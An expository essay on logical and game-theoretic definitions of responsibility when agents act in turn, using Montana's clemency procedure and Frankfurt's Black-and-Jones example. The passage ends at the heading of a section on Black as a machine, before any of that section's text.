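# Responsibility when agents act in turn: waiting, unused plans and hidden intentions

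## Game trees, strategies and a clemency procedure

Theories of responsibility try to determine which agents are responsible for an outcome, and why. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for one person and one act. Logicians and game theorists have since written definitions exact enough to compute, first for groups whose members all choose once and at the same time. In many decisions, however, agents act in turn. For example, a committee votes and then an official signs or refuses to sign. The official sees what the committee did, and sometimes never gets a turn.

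Most formal work on responsibility holds an agent responsible for a result either because the agent could have prevented it or because the agent made sure it happened. In *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes*, Shi and Naumov (2025) argue that the first idea extends fairly easily to agents who act in turn, but the second does not. Their running example comes from Montana.

### The Montana procedure

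In the United States, a person whom a state court has convicted, and who has run out of appeals, can ask the state's Governor for clemency. Barry Beach did so in 2014. He was serving a sentence of 100 years without parole for the killing of Kim Nees, a 17-year-old classmate. In Montana the application went first to a Board of Pardons and Parole. The law then in force, *Cases of executive clemency* in the Montana Code Annotated (2013), barred the Governor from acting at all if the Board's hearing panel recommended denial, except where the sentence was death. If the panel recommended clemency, the Governor could still grant or refuse it. (A law of 2015 gave the Governor the final decision whatever the Board recommends, according to the Montana Board of Pardons and Parole's *Executive Clemency* page.)

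Shi and Naumov turn the older procedure into a small tree. At its starting point the Board chooses between denying and recommending clemency. A denial ends the matter. A recommendation leads to a second point, where the Governor chooses between refusing and granting. That makes three possible outcomes:

- **w1**: the Board denies clemency. The prisoner stays in prison, and the Governor never chooses.
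- **w2**: the Board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses it. The prisoner stays in prison.
- **w3**: the Board recommends clemency and the Governor grants it. The prisoner goes free.

The real procedure had more steps than the tree, which reduces it to two choices. The panel first voted on whether to hold a hearing, then ordered an investigation, and clemency could take several forms short of a pardon. Treating the Board as a single agent is a bigger simplification, since its members vote, and assessing a particular member's responsibility would require a larger tree.

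### A Governor who waits

Suppose the Governor wants the prisoner to stay in prison. He can wait for the Board's decision, because he can still refuse if it recommends clemency. If the Board denies clemency, as in w1, he gets what he wants without acting or showing anyone what he would have done. A Governor who was eager to grant clemency would have left no record in w1 either.

There is a case for holding the first Governor responsible for the prisoner's staying in prison, because his plan guaranteed that result from the beginning. But he took no action, and he differs from the second Governor only in having that plan, which he never had occasion to carry out.

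Beach's own application ended in w1, although the Governor seems to have favored clemency. The Associated Press (2014) reported that in April 2014 Steve Bullock took the unusual step of writing to the Board to ask it to consider whether Beach had served enough time. The Board denied clemency that June. Its members said in the Associated Press' *Parole board rejects Barry Beach's clemency request* (2014) that a key factor was that Beach had not admitted to the killing. Bullock said he was disappointed, according to KSL's *Montana board rejects Barry Beach's clemency*. The letter was evidence of his intentions, but writing a letter is not a move in the tree, and asking the Board to consider a commutation doesn't quite prove that he would have granted one. He did grant Beach clemency in November 2015, after the law had changed. Without the letter, an observer could not have learned anything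 about his intentions from w1.

### Trees, paths and strategies

A *game tree* starts from a single point and branches a finite number of times. Each branching point belongs to one agent, who picks the branch that play follows. Each end point is an outcome, labelled with the statements that are true in it. For example, "the prisoner stays in prison" is true in w1 and w2 but not in w3. Game theorists call this structure an extensive form game, and they usually add numbers for how much each player values each outcome. Shi and Naumov leave these numbers out, so their structure is strictly a "game form" in the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019). The omission matters for the puzzle because the tree then doesn't include the waiting Governor's wish, so a definition that uses only the tree cannot depend on it.

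The *path of play* is the sequence of points that play passes through on the way to an outcome. Branches never rejoin, so each outcome has exactly one path, and any fact about an outcome is also a fact about the history that produced it. The path to w2 runs from the Board's point through the Governor's point. The path to w1 goes straight from the Board's point, without passing through the Governor's.

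A *strategy* fixes what an agent will do at every one of its points, including those that play never reaches. The Board has two strategies, deny and recommend. The Governor also has two, "refuse if the Board recommends" and "grant if the Board recommends". In w1 the Governor does nothing, but under this definition he still has a strategy and trivially follows it. There are four possible pairs of strategies but only three outcomes, because both pairs in which the Board denies clemency end in w1. A table of strategies would keep those two pairs apart but lose the order of the moves. An observer can work out both agents' strategies from w2 or w3, but only the Board's from w1.

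An agent has the *power to guarantee* a result at a given point if, from that point on, the agent has a single strategy that secures the result whatever the other agents do. At the start, the Board cannot guarantee that the prisoner goes free, even if the Governor is eager to free him, because the Governor could refuse. The Governor can guarantee at the start that the prisoner stays in prison. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) describes the strategy, which is to wait for the Board and reject the petition if the Board recommends clemency. A Governor who fully intends to grant clemency also has this power, because it depends on which strategies are available to him, not on which one he chooses.

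### Working backwards from the outcomes

In a tree this small one can see the powers by inspection. For larger trees there is a mechanical method, backward induction, which starts at the outcomes and moves towards the root. Take an agent *a* and a set *X* of outcomes, those in which the result holds. Shi and Naumov write win*ₐ*(*X*) for the set of points from which *a* can guarantee that play ends in *X*, and three rules build it up:

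1. Every outcome in *X* goes into the set.
2. A point where *a* chooses goes in if **at least one** of the points directly after it is in.
3. A point where another agent chooses goes in if **all** of the points directly after it are in.

The definition takes the smallest set that obeys the rules, so the set contains only the points the rules require. Without this minimality condition, the set of all points in the tree would also qualify, and every agent would have the power to guarantee everything.

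The first case is "the prisoner stays in prison", where *X* contains w1 and w2. Rule 1 puts both in the Board's set. The Governor's point belongs to someone else, so it falls under rule 3, which leaves it out because w3 is not in the set. The Board's own point needs only one successor in the set, and w1 is one, so it is included. The Board therefore has the power at the start and loses it by recommending clemency.

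For the Governor, w1 and w2 go into the set as before. His own point goes in by rule 2, since he can move to w2. The Board's point goes in by rule 3, since both of its successors, w1 and the Governor's point, are already in the set. The Governor therefore has the power while he is still waiting for his turn, because each of the Board's moves leads to an outcome that suits him or a point from which he can reach one.

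For "the prisoner goes free", *X* contains only w3. When we check the Board's power, the Governor's point fails rule 3 because w2 is out. The Board's own point is also out because neither of its successors, w1 and the Governor's point, is in. The Board therefore never has the power before w3 itself. When we check the Governor's power, his own point is in because he can move to w3, but the Board's point stays out because the Board could move to w1.

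| Who can guarantee what | At the Board's point | At the Governor's point |
|---|---|---|
| Board: stays in prison | yes | no |
| Governor: stays in prison | yes | yes |
| Board: goes free | no | no |
| Governor: goes free | no | yes |

Either agent alone can keep the prisoner in prison, but freeing him requires both. Once the Board has recommended clemency, the Governor can guarantee either result, using a different strategy for each.

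A theorem by Shi and Naumov gives a way to check such a table. They prove that at every point in a tree with two agents, either one agent can guarantee a result or the other can guarantee its opposite, but never both. They can't both do so, because playing the two strategies against each other would lead to an outcome where the result both holds and fails. The rules ensure that at least one of them can. If the first agent fails rule 2 at its own point, every successor is out for that agent. Working up from the outcomes, we find that every successor is then in for the other agent and the opposite result, as rule 3 requires. If the first agent fails rule 3 at the other's point, some successor is out for the first agent, and the other agent can move there. In the table, the first and last rows are opposites in both columns, and so are the two middle rows.

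The theorem is related to an older result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, Ernst Zermelo already knew in 1913 that one of the players has a winning strategy in every game of finite length. With more than two agents, this is no longer always true. For example, if three people vote in turn and the majority decides, none of them can guarantee either result at the start.

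A small change in a procedure can completely change who holds these powers. In death penalty cases, the 2013 statute sent the application to the Governor whatever the panel decided. The tree for such a case therefore has a decision point for the Governor after each of the Board's moves. The same rules then give the Governor the power to guarantee either result from the start, and the Board no power over either.

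### Responsibility for what happened

"Responsible" has more than one meaning. A ship's captain is responsible for the ship's safety in the sense that he has a duty to protect it. If the ship sinks, people may also hold him responsible for the wreck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls the first kind prospective and the second retrospective; the formal literature more often uses *forward-looking* and *backward-looking*. The definitions that use these powers are only about backward-looking responsibility. Montana's Board had a forward-looking responsibility to base its recommendation on the circumstances of the crime, the applicant's record and his social conditions. Whether the Board is responsible, in w1, for the prisoner staying in prison is a backward-looking question, and the answer could be yes even if the Board did its duty perfectly.

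Engineers who check computer systems use similar words differently. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) calls responsibility "backward" when it concerns one particular run of a system, and the contrast with "forward" does not concern duties.

Shi and Naumov's backward-looking responsibility requires an agent that makes choices affecting the outcome. A faulty gasket makes no choices, so it can be responsible for a car's breaking down only in a causal sense. The agent need not be fit for blame or punishment, and Shi and Naumov count animals and AI systems as agents on the same terms as people. If the prisoner goes free, an agent responsible for it may deserve praise or blame, depending on whether the prisoner ought to have gone free, which the tree does not show.

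Legal liability is distinct from all of these. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a customer who slips and breaks a vase in a shop may owe the owner something even though nobody thinks he is blameworthy. Under strict liability, a person can be answerable for a harm she could not have prevented. She is not responsible under a definition based on what an agent could have prevented, but this is no objection to the definition, because it was never meant as a theory of who should pay.

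### What the model takes for granted

Philosophers commonly set two conditions for holding someone responsible. The person must have controlled the choice and known how it would affect the result. Shi and Naumov build both conditions into the tree. The agent choosing at each point fully controls which branch comes next. Every agent knows the whole tree, knows that the others know it, and sees all earlier moves before choosing. Shi and Naumov keep the tree finite partly because people have limited minds and could not take in an infinite one.

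An agent can know the game tree without knowing what the others will do. The Board knows that the Governor could refuse clemency, but unless he writes a letter, it does not know whether he would.

Agents move one at a time, so the model cannot represent truly simultaneous choices or moves that stay hidden from the next agent. Long relationships without a natural first move are also hard to draw as a tree. Chance can be included as an extra agent, usually called Nature, who picks a branch, but the branches carry no probabilities. So if an agent's plan works unless Nature takes one particular branch, the agent lacks the power to guarantee the result, whether that branch represents a coin toss or a one-in-a-million accident.

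## What a single-step model records and what it loses

In a single-step model every agent chooses once, at the same time as the others, and a table lists the result of each combination of choices. Clemency fits such a table if the Board and the Governor post sealed letters on the same day and the prisoner goes free only when both letters support him. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, draw the table for a prisoner on death row. For a prison sentence it looks like this:

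| | Governor refuses | Governor grants |
|---|---|---|
| **Board denies** | stays in prison | stays in prison |
| **Board recommends** | stays in prison | goes free |

Logicians have proposed several definitions of responsibility for tables like this one. The three that matter most here do not all agree on any cell.

### Three definitions

An agent *deliberatively sees to* a result if its choice guarantees the result whatever the others choose, and the result was not already certain. The phrase comes from STIT logic (short for "seeing to it that"), which philosophers developed to analyze agency. Naumov and Tao (2023) point out in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* that without the condition about certainty, everybody would constantly be seeing to it that 2 + 2 = 4. Horty and Belnap (1995) rule this out in *The deliberative stit* by requiring that the result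 could still fail to occur at the moment of choice.

An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for a result if the result happened and the agent had a choice that was guaranteed to prevent it, whatever the others chose. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed the principle behind this idea, that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. That condition is vague when several people act together. Jiang and Naumov, like most recent writers in this line of research, take it to mean that the person could have prevented the result without help.

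*Passive responsibility* is a weaker notion, which applies when a result happened and the agent could have prevented it by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (Lorini, Longin and Mayor, 2014) pairs it with "active" responsibility, which is the same as deliberative seeing-to-it. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) describes the contrast as making something happen versus letting it happen. In its example, a robot looking after a plant fails to water it, no rain falls, and the plant dies. The robot is passively responsible, since watering would have saved the plant, but it isn't actively responsible, since rain could have saved the plant anyway.

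The differences are easier to see in symbols. Let *d* be the agent's actual choice and *o* the actual choices of all the others, and let *d′* and *o′* stand for any choices they might have made. For a result φ:

- The agent **sees to** φ if φ holds at (*d*, *o′*) for every *o′*, and fails at some (*d′*, *o′*).
- The agent is **counterfactually responsible** for φ if φ holds at (*d*, *o*), and there is a *d′* such that φ fails at (*d′*, *o′*) for every *o′*.
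- The agent is **passively responsible** for φ if φ holds at (*d*, *o*), and there is a *d′* such that φ fails at (*d′*, *o*).

Counterfactual responsibility implies passive responsibility, because a choice that would prevent the outcome whatever the others did would also have prevented it given what they actually did. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) makes this comparison with Naumov and Tao's definition. Passive responsibility doesn't imply counterfactual responsibility, and seeing-to-it neither implies nor follows from either one.

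### The verdicts on clemency

| Choices | Result | Who sees to it | Who is counterfactually responsible | Who is passively responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board denies, Governor refuses | prison | both | neither | neither |
| Board denies, Governor grants | prison | Board | neither | Board |
| Board recommends, Governor refuses | prison | Governor | neither | Governor |
| Board recommends, Governor grants | free | neither | both | both |

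In the first row, the Board's denial was enough to keep the prisoner in prison, and so was the Governor's refusal, so each saw to it that he stayed there. But neither could have freed him alone. In Jiang and Naumov's version, the prisoner is executed and a DNA test later proves him innocent. One can argue that the Board and the Governor are both responsible for his death, since each took an action that guaranteed it. But neither is responsible under the counterfactual definition. Neither is passively responsible either, because the prisoner would still have died if only one of them had changed his mind.

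In the second row the Governor supported clemency and the Board blocked it. The Board is passively responsible, since the Governor's letter was favorable and a favorable letter from the Board would have freed the prisoner. But the Board isn't counterfactually responsible, because when it wrote its letter, nothing it could have written would have guaranteed his release. The third row is the same case with the roles reversed.

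The last row reverses the first. Either agent could have kept the prisoner in prison, so both are counterfactually responsible for his release, but neither guaranteed it.

Nobody is counterfactually responsible for imprisonment in any of the three cells where it occurs. This follows from a general law that Naumov and Tao call the Fairness axiom in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018). If a group is to blame for a fact in one play of a single-step game, then it is to blame in every play in which the fact is true. The law holds because the power to prevent something is fixed by the game as a whole. Each agent has or lacks that power before anyone chooses, and no choice changes that.

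### Possible failure and guaranteed failure

Seeing-to-it and counterfactual responsibility both require that the result could have failed to happen, but counterfactual responsibility also requires that the agent could have made certain of preventing it. Shi and Naumov illustrate the difference with an athlete who decides not to compete in the Olympic Games. By staying at home, she sees to it that she doesn't win a gold medal, which she might otherwise have won. But she isn't counterfactually responsible for not winning, because no strategy guarantees an Olympic victory.

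Her position is the same as the Board's. Suppose her rivals have either a good day or a bad one, and she wins only if she competes and they have a bad one. This gives the clemency table again, with "stay at home" in place of "deny". If she stays at home, she is passively responsible for not winning if her rivals run badly, because she would have won by competing, but not if they run well.

An example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which Naumov and Tao (2023) work through, shows how heavily responsibility can depend on a number. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

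- If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, neither company sees to their death, and both are counterfactually responsible for it.
- If it takes 80, company A alone sees to their death, and company A alone is counterfactually responsible.
- If it takes 50, both companies see to it, and neither is counterfactually responsible.

Passive responsibility agrees with counterfactual responsibility in all three cases. The companies act the same way in each case, so someone who watched them dump the pollutant without knowing the threshold could not tell which verdict was right. Lowering the threshold from 120 to 50 makes the river more fragile, yet it removes both companies' counterfactual responsibility.

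Some cases also fall under neither seeing-to-it nor passive responsibility. Parker and colleagues imagine three men who push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No man's push guaranteed the fall, and no man could have prevented it by stopping while the other two kept pushing. Yet it seems wrong to say that none of them is responsible.

### Defining one notion through the other

The verdicts on clemency suggest that seeing-to-it and counterfactual responsibility are simply different ideas. Naumov and Tao (2023) prove that in single-step games they are more closely related than that. Write S*ₐ*φ for "agent *a* deliberatively sees to it that φ" and C*ₐ*φ for "agent *a* is counterfactually responsible for φ". Their theorem states that

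C*ₐ*φ = φ and S*ₐ* not S*ₐ* not φ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. "S*ₐ* not φ" means that the agent sees to it that φ fails, and "not S*ₐ* not φ" means that the agent doesn't do that. Putting another S*ₐ* in front adds that the agent's own choice guaranteed this omission, and that the omission was not already certain. So the agent had a way to make φ fail and chose something else. Naumov and Tao trace the idea to the philosopher G. H. von Wright, who called it "forbearing" when a person can do something and does not. An agent is then counterfactually responsible for φ if φ holds and the agent forbore to prevent it.

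To prove this, suppose first that the agent is counterfactually responsible for φ. Then φ is true, so the agent's actual choice doesn't guarantee "not φ". Whether an agent sees to something depends only on that agent's choice, so given this choice the agent fails to see to "not φ" whatever the others do. This omission was not certain, because the agent had another choice that would have guaranteed "not φ". The right-hand side of the formula therefore holds. Conversely, suppose that the right-hand side holds. Since the omission was not certain, the agent sees to "not φ" in some cell. The agent's choice in that cell guarantees "not φ", and it was available. Since φ happened, the agent is counterfactually responsible.

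We can check the formula on the cell where the Board recommends clemency, the Governor grants it and the prisoner goes free. Let φ be "the prisoner goes free" and let the agent be the Board. In the top row, the Board denies clemency and so sees to it that the prisoner stays in prison. In the bottom row, it recommends clemency, which guarantees that it does not see to this. So "S not S not φ" is true for the Board throughout the bottom row. The prisoner goes free in only one of that row's two cells, and by the formula, the Board is counterfactually responsible there, which agrees with the table of verdicts.

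For imprisonment, the formula gives the opposite result and is false in every cell. The Board has no choice that guarantees the prisoner's release, so it never sees to the release. It is therefore certain that the Board doesn't see to it, and nobody deliberatively sees to something that is certain.

In the other direction, no formula built from counterfactual responsibility, however long, is equivalent to seeing-to-it. Naumov and Tao prove this with two single-player games that differ only in whether one of the player's actions guarantees the result or leaves it to chance. The clemency table is also enough to prove it, by a method that Cui and Naumov (2023) apply to infinite trees in *Responsibility in Infinite Games*. The method is to start with one statement, collect every condition that can be built from it, and check which sets of cells those conditions pick out.

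"The prisoner stays in prison" is true in three cells, and its negation is true in one. Nobody is ever counterfactually responsible for imprisonment, so that condition is true in no cell. Each agent is counterfactually responsible for release only in the one cell where release happens, so this adds no new condition. Combining conditions with "and" or "not" adds only a condition that is true in all four cells. Nobody can be counterfactually responsible for something that is true in all the cells or in none, so no further conditions can be added. Every condition in the collection is therefore true in zero, one, three or four cells. "The Board sees to it that the prisoner stays in prison" is true in two, the cells of the top row, so no expression in the collection can mean the same thing.

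In single-step games, counterfactual responsibility can be defined through seeing-to-it, but Shi and Naumov prove that in game trees neither notion can be defined through the other.

### Counterfactual responsibility in a tree

When agents act in turn, a definition of counterfactual responsibility has to specify when the agent must have had the power to prevent the result. For Shi and Naumov, an agent is counterfactually responsible for a result if the result holds in the outcome and, at some point on the path of play, the agent could have guaranteed that it would not. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) gives a similar definition for groups, but also requires that the group could have prevented the result given what it knew at that point.

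The powers at the two decision points of the Montana tree settle all three outcomes:

- In **w1**, where the Board denies clemency, the path passes through the Board's point only. Neither agent could guarantee release there, so neither is counterfactually responsible for the prisoner's staying in prison.
- In **w2**, where the Governor refuses after a recommendation, the path also passes through the Governor's point, where he could have guaranteed release by granting clemency. He is counterfactually responsible. The Board never had that power and is not.
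- In **w3**, the prisoner goes free. Both agents could have guaranteed imprisonment from the start, so both are counterfactually responsible for his release.

The Fairness axiom is false here because the prisoner stays in prison in both w1 and w2, but the Governor is counterfactually responsible only in w2. In a tree, an agent can gain a power partway through, and here the Board's recommendation gives the Governor his power.

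Suppose the law reversed the order, so that the Governor decides first. If he refuses clemency, the matter ends there (v1). If he supports it, the Board makes the final decision and either denies clemency (v2) or approves it (v3). Because the two agents have exchanged roles, their verdicts are exchanged too. Nobody is counterfactually responsible for imprisonment in v1, only the Board is in v2, and both agents are counterfactually responsible for release in v3.

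### Two orders, one table

Any tree can be turned into a table by giving each strategy of one agent a row and each strategy of the other a column. The Montana tree gives two strategies to each agent, and the result is the clemency table. The tree in which the Governor moves first also gives two strategies to each agent, and again the prisoner goes free only if both support him. Shi and Naumov observe that the table is identical, and they build an argument on it:

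1. The tree in which the Board moves first and the tree in which the Governor moves first have the same table.
2. The correct verdicts about counterfactual responsibility differ between the two trees, even for the same cell of the table.
3. A definition stated on the table gives one verdict for each cell.

It follows that no definition stated on the table can be correct for both trees. The cells affected are the two in which one agent supports clemency and the other opposes it:

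| Choices | Counterfactually responsible if the Board moves first | Counterfactually responsible if the Governor moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Board denies, Governor refuses | nobody (w1) | nobody (v1) |
| Board denies, Governor grants | nobody (w1) | Board (v2) |
| Board recommends, Governor refuses | Governor (w2) | nobody (v1) |
| Board recommends, Governor grants | both (w3) | both (v3) |

In every row, the first mover's verdict matches single-step counterfactual responsibility, and the second mover's matches passive responsibility. This happens in any procedure in which two agents move at most once each and the second sees what the first has done. The first mover can prevent a result only with a choice that works whatever comes later. The second mover already knows the other's choice, so for that agent "could have guaranteed otherwise" amounts to "could have prevented it, given what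 the other did". Both tests can be applied to the table, but we need to know who moved first to tell which test applies to which agent.

In the bottom row, both agents are responsible whatever the order because, as Jiang and Naumov explain, an agent who can prevent something without knowing the others' choices can use the same action when it knows more. Putting simultaneous choices into an order therefore never reduces the number of counterfactually responsible agents. It can increase the number, which is why it sometimes closes a responsibility gap.

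The third premise is hard to dispute. The first depends on what the cells contain. If each cell gave the end point of the tree and not just the prisoner's fate, the two tables would differ. Both cells of the top row would read w1 if the Board moved first, and both cells of the left column would read v1 if the Governor did. These repetitions would show who moved first, and a definition could use them. But this puts the order of moves into the outcomes, and the argument is about tables that contain only the results for which somebody might be responsible.

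The second premise is more open to challenge. In the cell where the Board is willing to free the prisoner and the Governor refuses, the prisoner would have gone free in both trees if the Governor had agreed. A critic could therefore ask why the Governor should escape responsibility by speaking first. The reply is that he can secure the prisoner's release only when he speaks second, because when he speaks first the Board might still deny it.

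Someone who finds this reply too generous to the Governor can use passive responsibility instead. It makes him responsible in both orders, and the table is enough to determine it. But applying it requires knowing what the other agent would have done. In v1 the Board never decides, so the outcome doesn't show whether it would have approved. De Giacomo and colleagues note the general difficulty that a history usually fits several strategies of the other side. The argument therefore shows only that a table is not enough if responsibility depends on what an agent had the power to secure at the points that play actually reached.

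### Why a table might be enough for rational choice

In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued that the table of strategies, with duplicates merged, contains everything relevant to a rational player's decision. A perfectly rational player could write out a complete strategy before the game began and hand it to an assistant, who would get the same result by following it as the player would by deciding at each point. If so, choosing well in a tree is just choosing well among the rows of a table. Some game theorists object that a threat can look sensible in a table even though nobody would carry it out when the time came.

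The view is convincing for clemency, because the order of moves doesn't change the advice one would give the Governor. If he wants the prisoner to stay in prison, he can ensure this by refusing, whether he moves first or second, and if he wants the prisoner freed, he never does worse by supporting clemency.

This doesn't conflict with Shi and Naumov's argument, because the advice and the verdict depend on different information. Before the game, a player compares whole plans by their results. Afterwards, a judge examines one history, including what the agent could have done and what the agent knew at each stage. Two plans can have the same results against everything the other side might do and still leave the agent in different positions along the way.

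Suppose the Board moves first, but before it meets, the Governor leaves a binding instruction to refuse clemency and goes somewhere out of reach. The Board recommends clemency, and his office refuses it. The outcome for the prisoner is the same as if the Governor had waited and refused in person. But a Governor who waited would have reached a point where his signature was enough to free the prisoner, because the Board had already recommended clemency. The absent Governor never reaches that point. When he signed the instruction, the Board could still have denied clemency, and by the time it recommended clemency, he could no longer change the outcome. Under the tree definition, the Governor who waited is therefore counterfactually responsible for the prisoner's staying in prison, but the absent Governor is not.

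This result is awkward because it gives officials an easy way to avoid responsibility by committing themselves early. A critic could reasonably call it a fault in the definition and hold the two Governors equally responsible, which amounts to rejecting the second premise. But the Governors differ in a way that most accounts of responsibility take seriously. The one who waited knew that his refusal alone was keeping the prisoner in prison, while the one who left the instruction didn't know this because it wasn't yet true.

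### Turns that never came, and what agents knew

Most obviously, a table omits the order of moves. It also cannot show that an agent never got a turn. The outcome w1 corresponds to two cells, one in which the Governor refuses and one in which he grants. Under the single-step definition, he sees to the prisoner's imprisonment in the first but not the second. In w1 itself he did neither, so anyone applying the definition has to pick a column for him, and the verdict depends on that choice.

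Montana's Governor had no decision to make after the Board's denial, so his silence was not a choice to do nothing. Single-step models do allow for such choices. Naumov and Tao count abstaining as an action, and *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who could have come and whose absence might result in a patient's death.

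Tables can represent some kinds of ignorance. Naumov and Tao let a game begin in any of several situations, and an agent may be unable to tell some of them apart. An agent is counterfactually responsible only if a single choice would have prevented the result in every situation the agent could not rule out. Likewise, an agent sees to a result only if its choice guarantees the result in all of those situations.

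Naumov and Tao's main example is an execution by shooting. A lone shooter who fires is responsible for the death under both definitions. If several shooters fire together, each sees to the death, but none is counterfactually responsible, because the others' bullets would have killed the prisoner anyway. If at least one rifle contains a blank and nobody knows which, no shooter is responsible under either definition, because none of them knows when pulling the trigger that the shot will kill. They quote an official procedure that calls for eight rifles, one to three of them loaded with blanks.

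The ignorance in this example is about how things stood before anybody acted. A table cannot represent an agent learning something from another agent's move. Lorini, Longin and Mayor distinguish three stages of knowledge: before an agent chooses, after it chooses but before it knows what the others chose, and after all the choices have become public. When everybody chooses at once, agents learn the others' choices only at the last stage, but when the Board goes first, the Governor knows its choice before he makes his own.

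One could try to get around this by treating the Board's decision as part of the starting situation, so that the Governor plays one small game after a denial and another after a recommendation. Naumov and Tao mention that chance events can be handled this way. But the Board would then no longer be an agent in the model, so we could not ask what it was responsible for.

The problem also arises in a well-known causation puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Naumov and Tao draw a table in which a throw may or may not break the bottle. They find that neither child is responsible under either definition, because neither throw made the breakage certain and neither child could have prevented it alone. Baier and colleagues object that the story doesn't say whether either child knew that the other had thrown, or whether Billy decided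 to throw because he knew that Suzy already had. In a game tree, Billy has a decision point for each thing Suzy might have done before he chooses. He can choose differently at each one if he saw what she did, but has to make the same choice at both if he doesn't know.

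## Frankfurt's example of the intervener who never has to act

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) gives a famous example that resembles the case of the Governor who waits for the Board. A man named Black wants another man, Jones, to perform a certain action. Black would rather not reveal his intentions unless he has to, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against the action, he will make sure that Jones decides to perform it and does so. Jones decides to perform the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

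Frankfurt leaves both the action and Black's method open. Black might use a terrible threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Frankfurt suggests that Black can predict Jones's choice because Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. In many later versions, the action is killing a man named Smith.

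### The argument

Frankfurt aimed the story at the *principle of alternative possibilities*, which holds that someone is morally responsible for an action only if he could have acted differently. Applied to the killing, his argument is:

1. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, because Black would have made him do it.
2. Black's readiness to step in had no influence on what Jones did or on why he did it.
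3. A circumstance that has no influence on what a person does, or why, does not change his moral responsibility for doing it.
4. If Black had not been there, Jones would have been morally responsible for killing Smith.
5. Jones is therefore morally responsible for killing Smith although he could not have avoided it, and the principle is false.

The third step may seem to need more argument, because people often excuse someone who says "I couldn't help it". Frankfurt answers that they accept the excuse because they take it to explain why the person acted. Jones could truthfully say that he had no alternative, but this would not help explain why he killed Smith.

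Frankfurt discusses a simpler case before introducing Black. Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a harsh penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to make him do it, but he acts only on his earlier decision. A critic can object that Jones still had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt introduces Black to answer this objection. Black is prepared to do whatever the critic thinks it would take to leave Jones with no alternative.

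Frankfurt proposes replacing the principle with the claim that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise. This excuses Jones if Black forced him into a killing he didn't want, but not if Jones acted for his own reasons.

Philosophers care about the principle largely because of determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism rules out alternatives, and responsibility requires them, then determinism also rules out responsibility. Rejecting the principle blocks this argument, but philosophers' views about Black and Jones don't simply follow their views about determinism. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) explains how someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can still agree with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control. *Freedom, Foreknowledge,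 and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends the view that responsibility is compatible with determinism but that Frankfurt's stories give no good reason to drop the principle.

### A principle credited to its critic

Several logic papers credit Frankfurt with the principle he was attacking. He states it in his first paragraph and calls it false at the start of his second. Jiang and Naumov, in their paper on responsibility gaps and diffusion, write that Frankfurt suggested it as a definition of responsibility. Cui and Naumov write that he proposed it, but add that he discusses many of its limitations. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) bases its definition on "Frankfurt's principle". *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a similar phrase, but cites papers on both sides of the debate.

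The misattribution doesn't affect any theorem, since the theorems depend on the definition and not its source. But it hides the fact that the paper these logicians cite contains a counterexample to the idea they take from it.

The logicians' definition, counterfactual responsibility, also changes the principle in two ways. First, the principle makes having an alternative necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, so someone who accepts it can still excuse a person who had an alternative but was blamelessly ignorant of the consequences. The definition makes the power to prevent a result sufficient as well, once the result has occurred. Second, the principle is about a person's actions, whereas the definition is about results, such as Smith's death. Frankfurt's case carries over to results fairly easily, but some philosophers who accept his verdict on actions resist the same verdict on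 results.

### Jones as the Board and Black as the Governor

The story fits the clemency tree. Jones moves first. If he kills Smith on his own, Black never gets a turn. If he starts to decide against it, Black either makes him do it or leaves him alone.

| Clemency | Black and Jones |
|---|---|
| w1: the Board denies | j1: Jones kills Smith on his own |
| w2: the Board recommends, the Governor refuses | j2: Jones starts to decide against it, Black makes him kill Smith |
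| w3: the Board recommends, the Governor grants | j3: Jones starts to decide against it, Black leaves him alone |
| The prisoner stays in prison (w1, w2) | Smith dies (j1, j2) |

The two trees have the same shape, so the agents have the same powers in both. At the start, Jones can't guarantee that Smith survives, because Black might step in. Black can't guarantee it either, because Jones might kill Smith unprompted. The path to j1 has no other decision point, so nobody is counterfactually responsible for Smith's death when Black stays idle. If Black steps in, he is counterfactually responsible, since he could have left Jones alone.

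Passive responsibility, which holds the other agent's strategy fixed, gives the same answer for j1. Black's strategy is to step in if necessary, so Smith would have died even if Jones had started to decide against killing him. If Black had secretly lost the nerve to step in, Jones would be passively responsible, although nobody watching could tell the difference. Black is not passively responsible in either case, because Jones killed Smith without his help.

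Jiang and Naumov treat this pattern in the clemency procedure as a responsibility gap, an outcome for which no single agent is responsible, and they consider such gaps generally undesirable. Frankfurt would instead fault the definition. That is more natural in Jones's case than in the Board's, because Jones killed a man deliberately and nothing about Black excuses him. Under Shi's proposed definition, which combines power with action, Jones is responsible but Black is not.

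### Black as a machine

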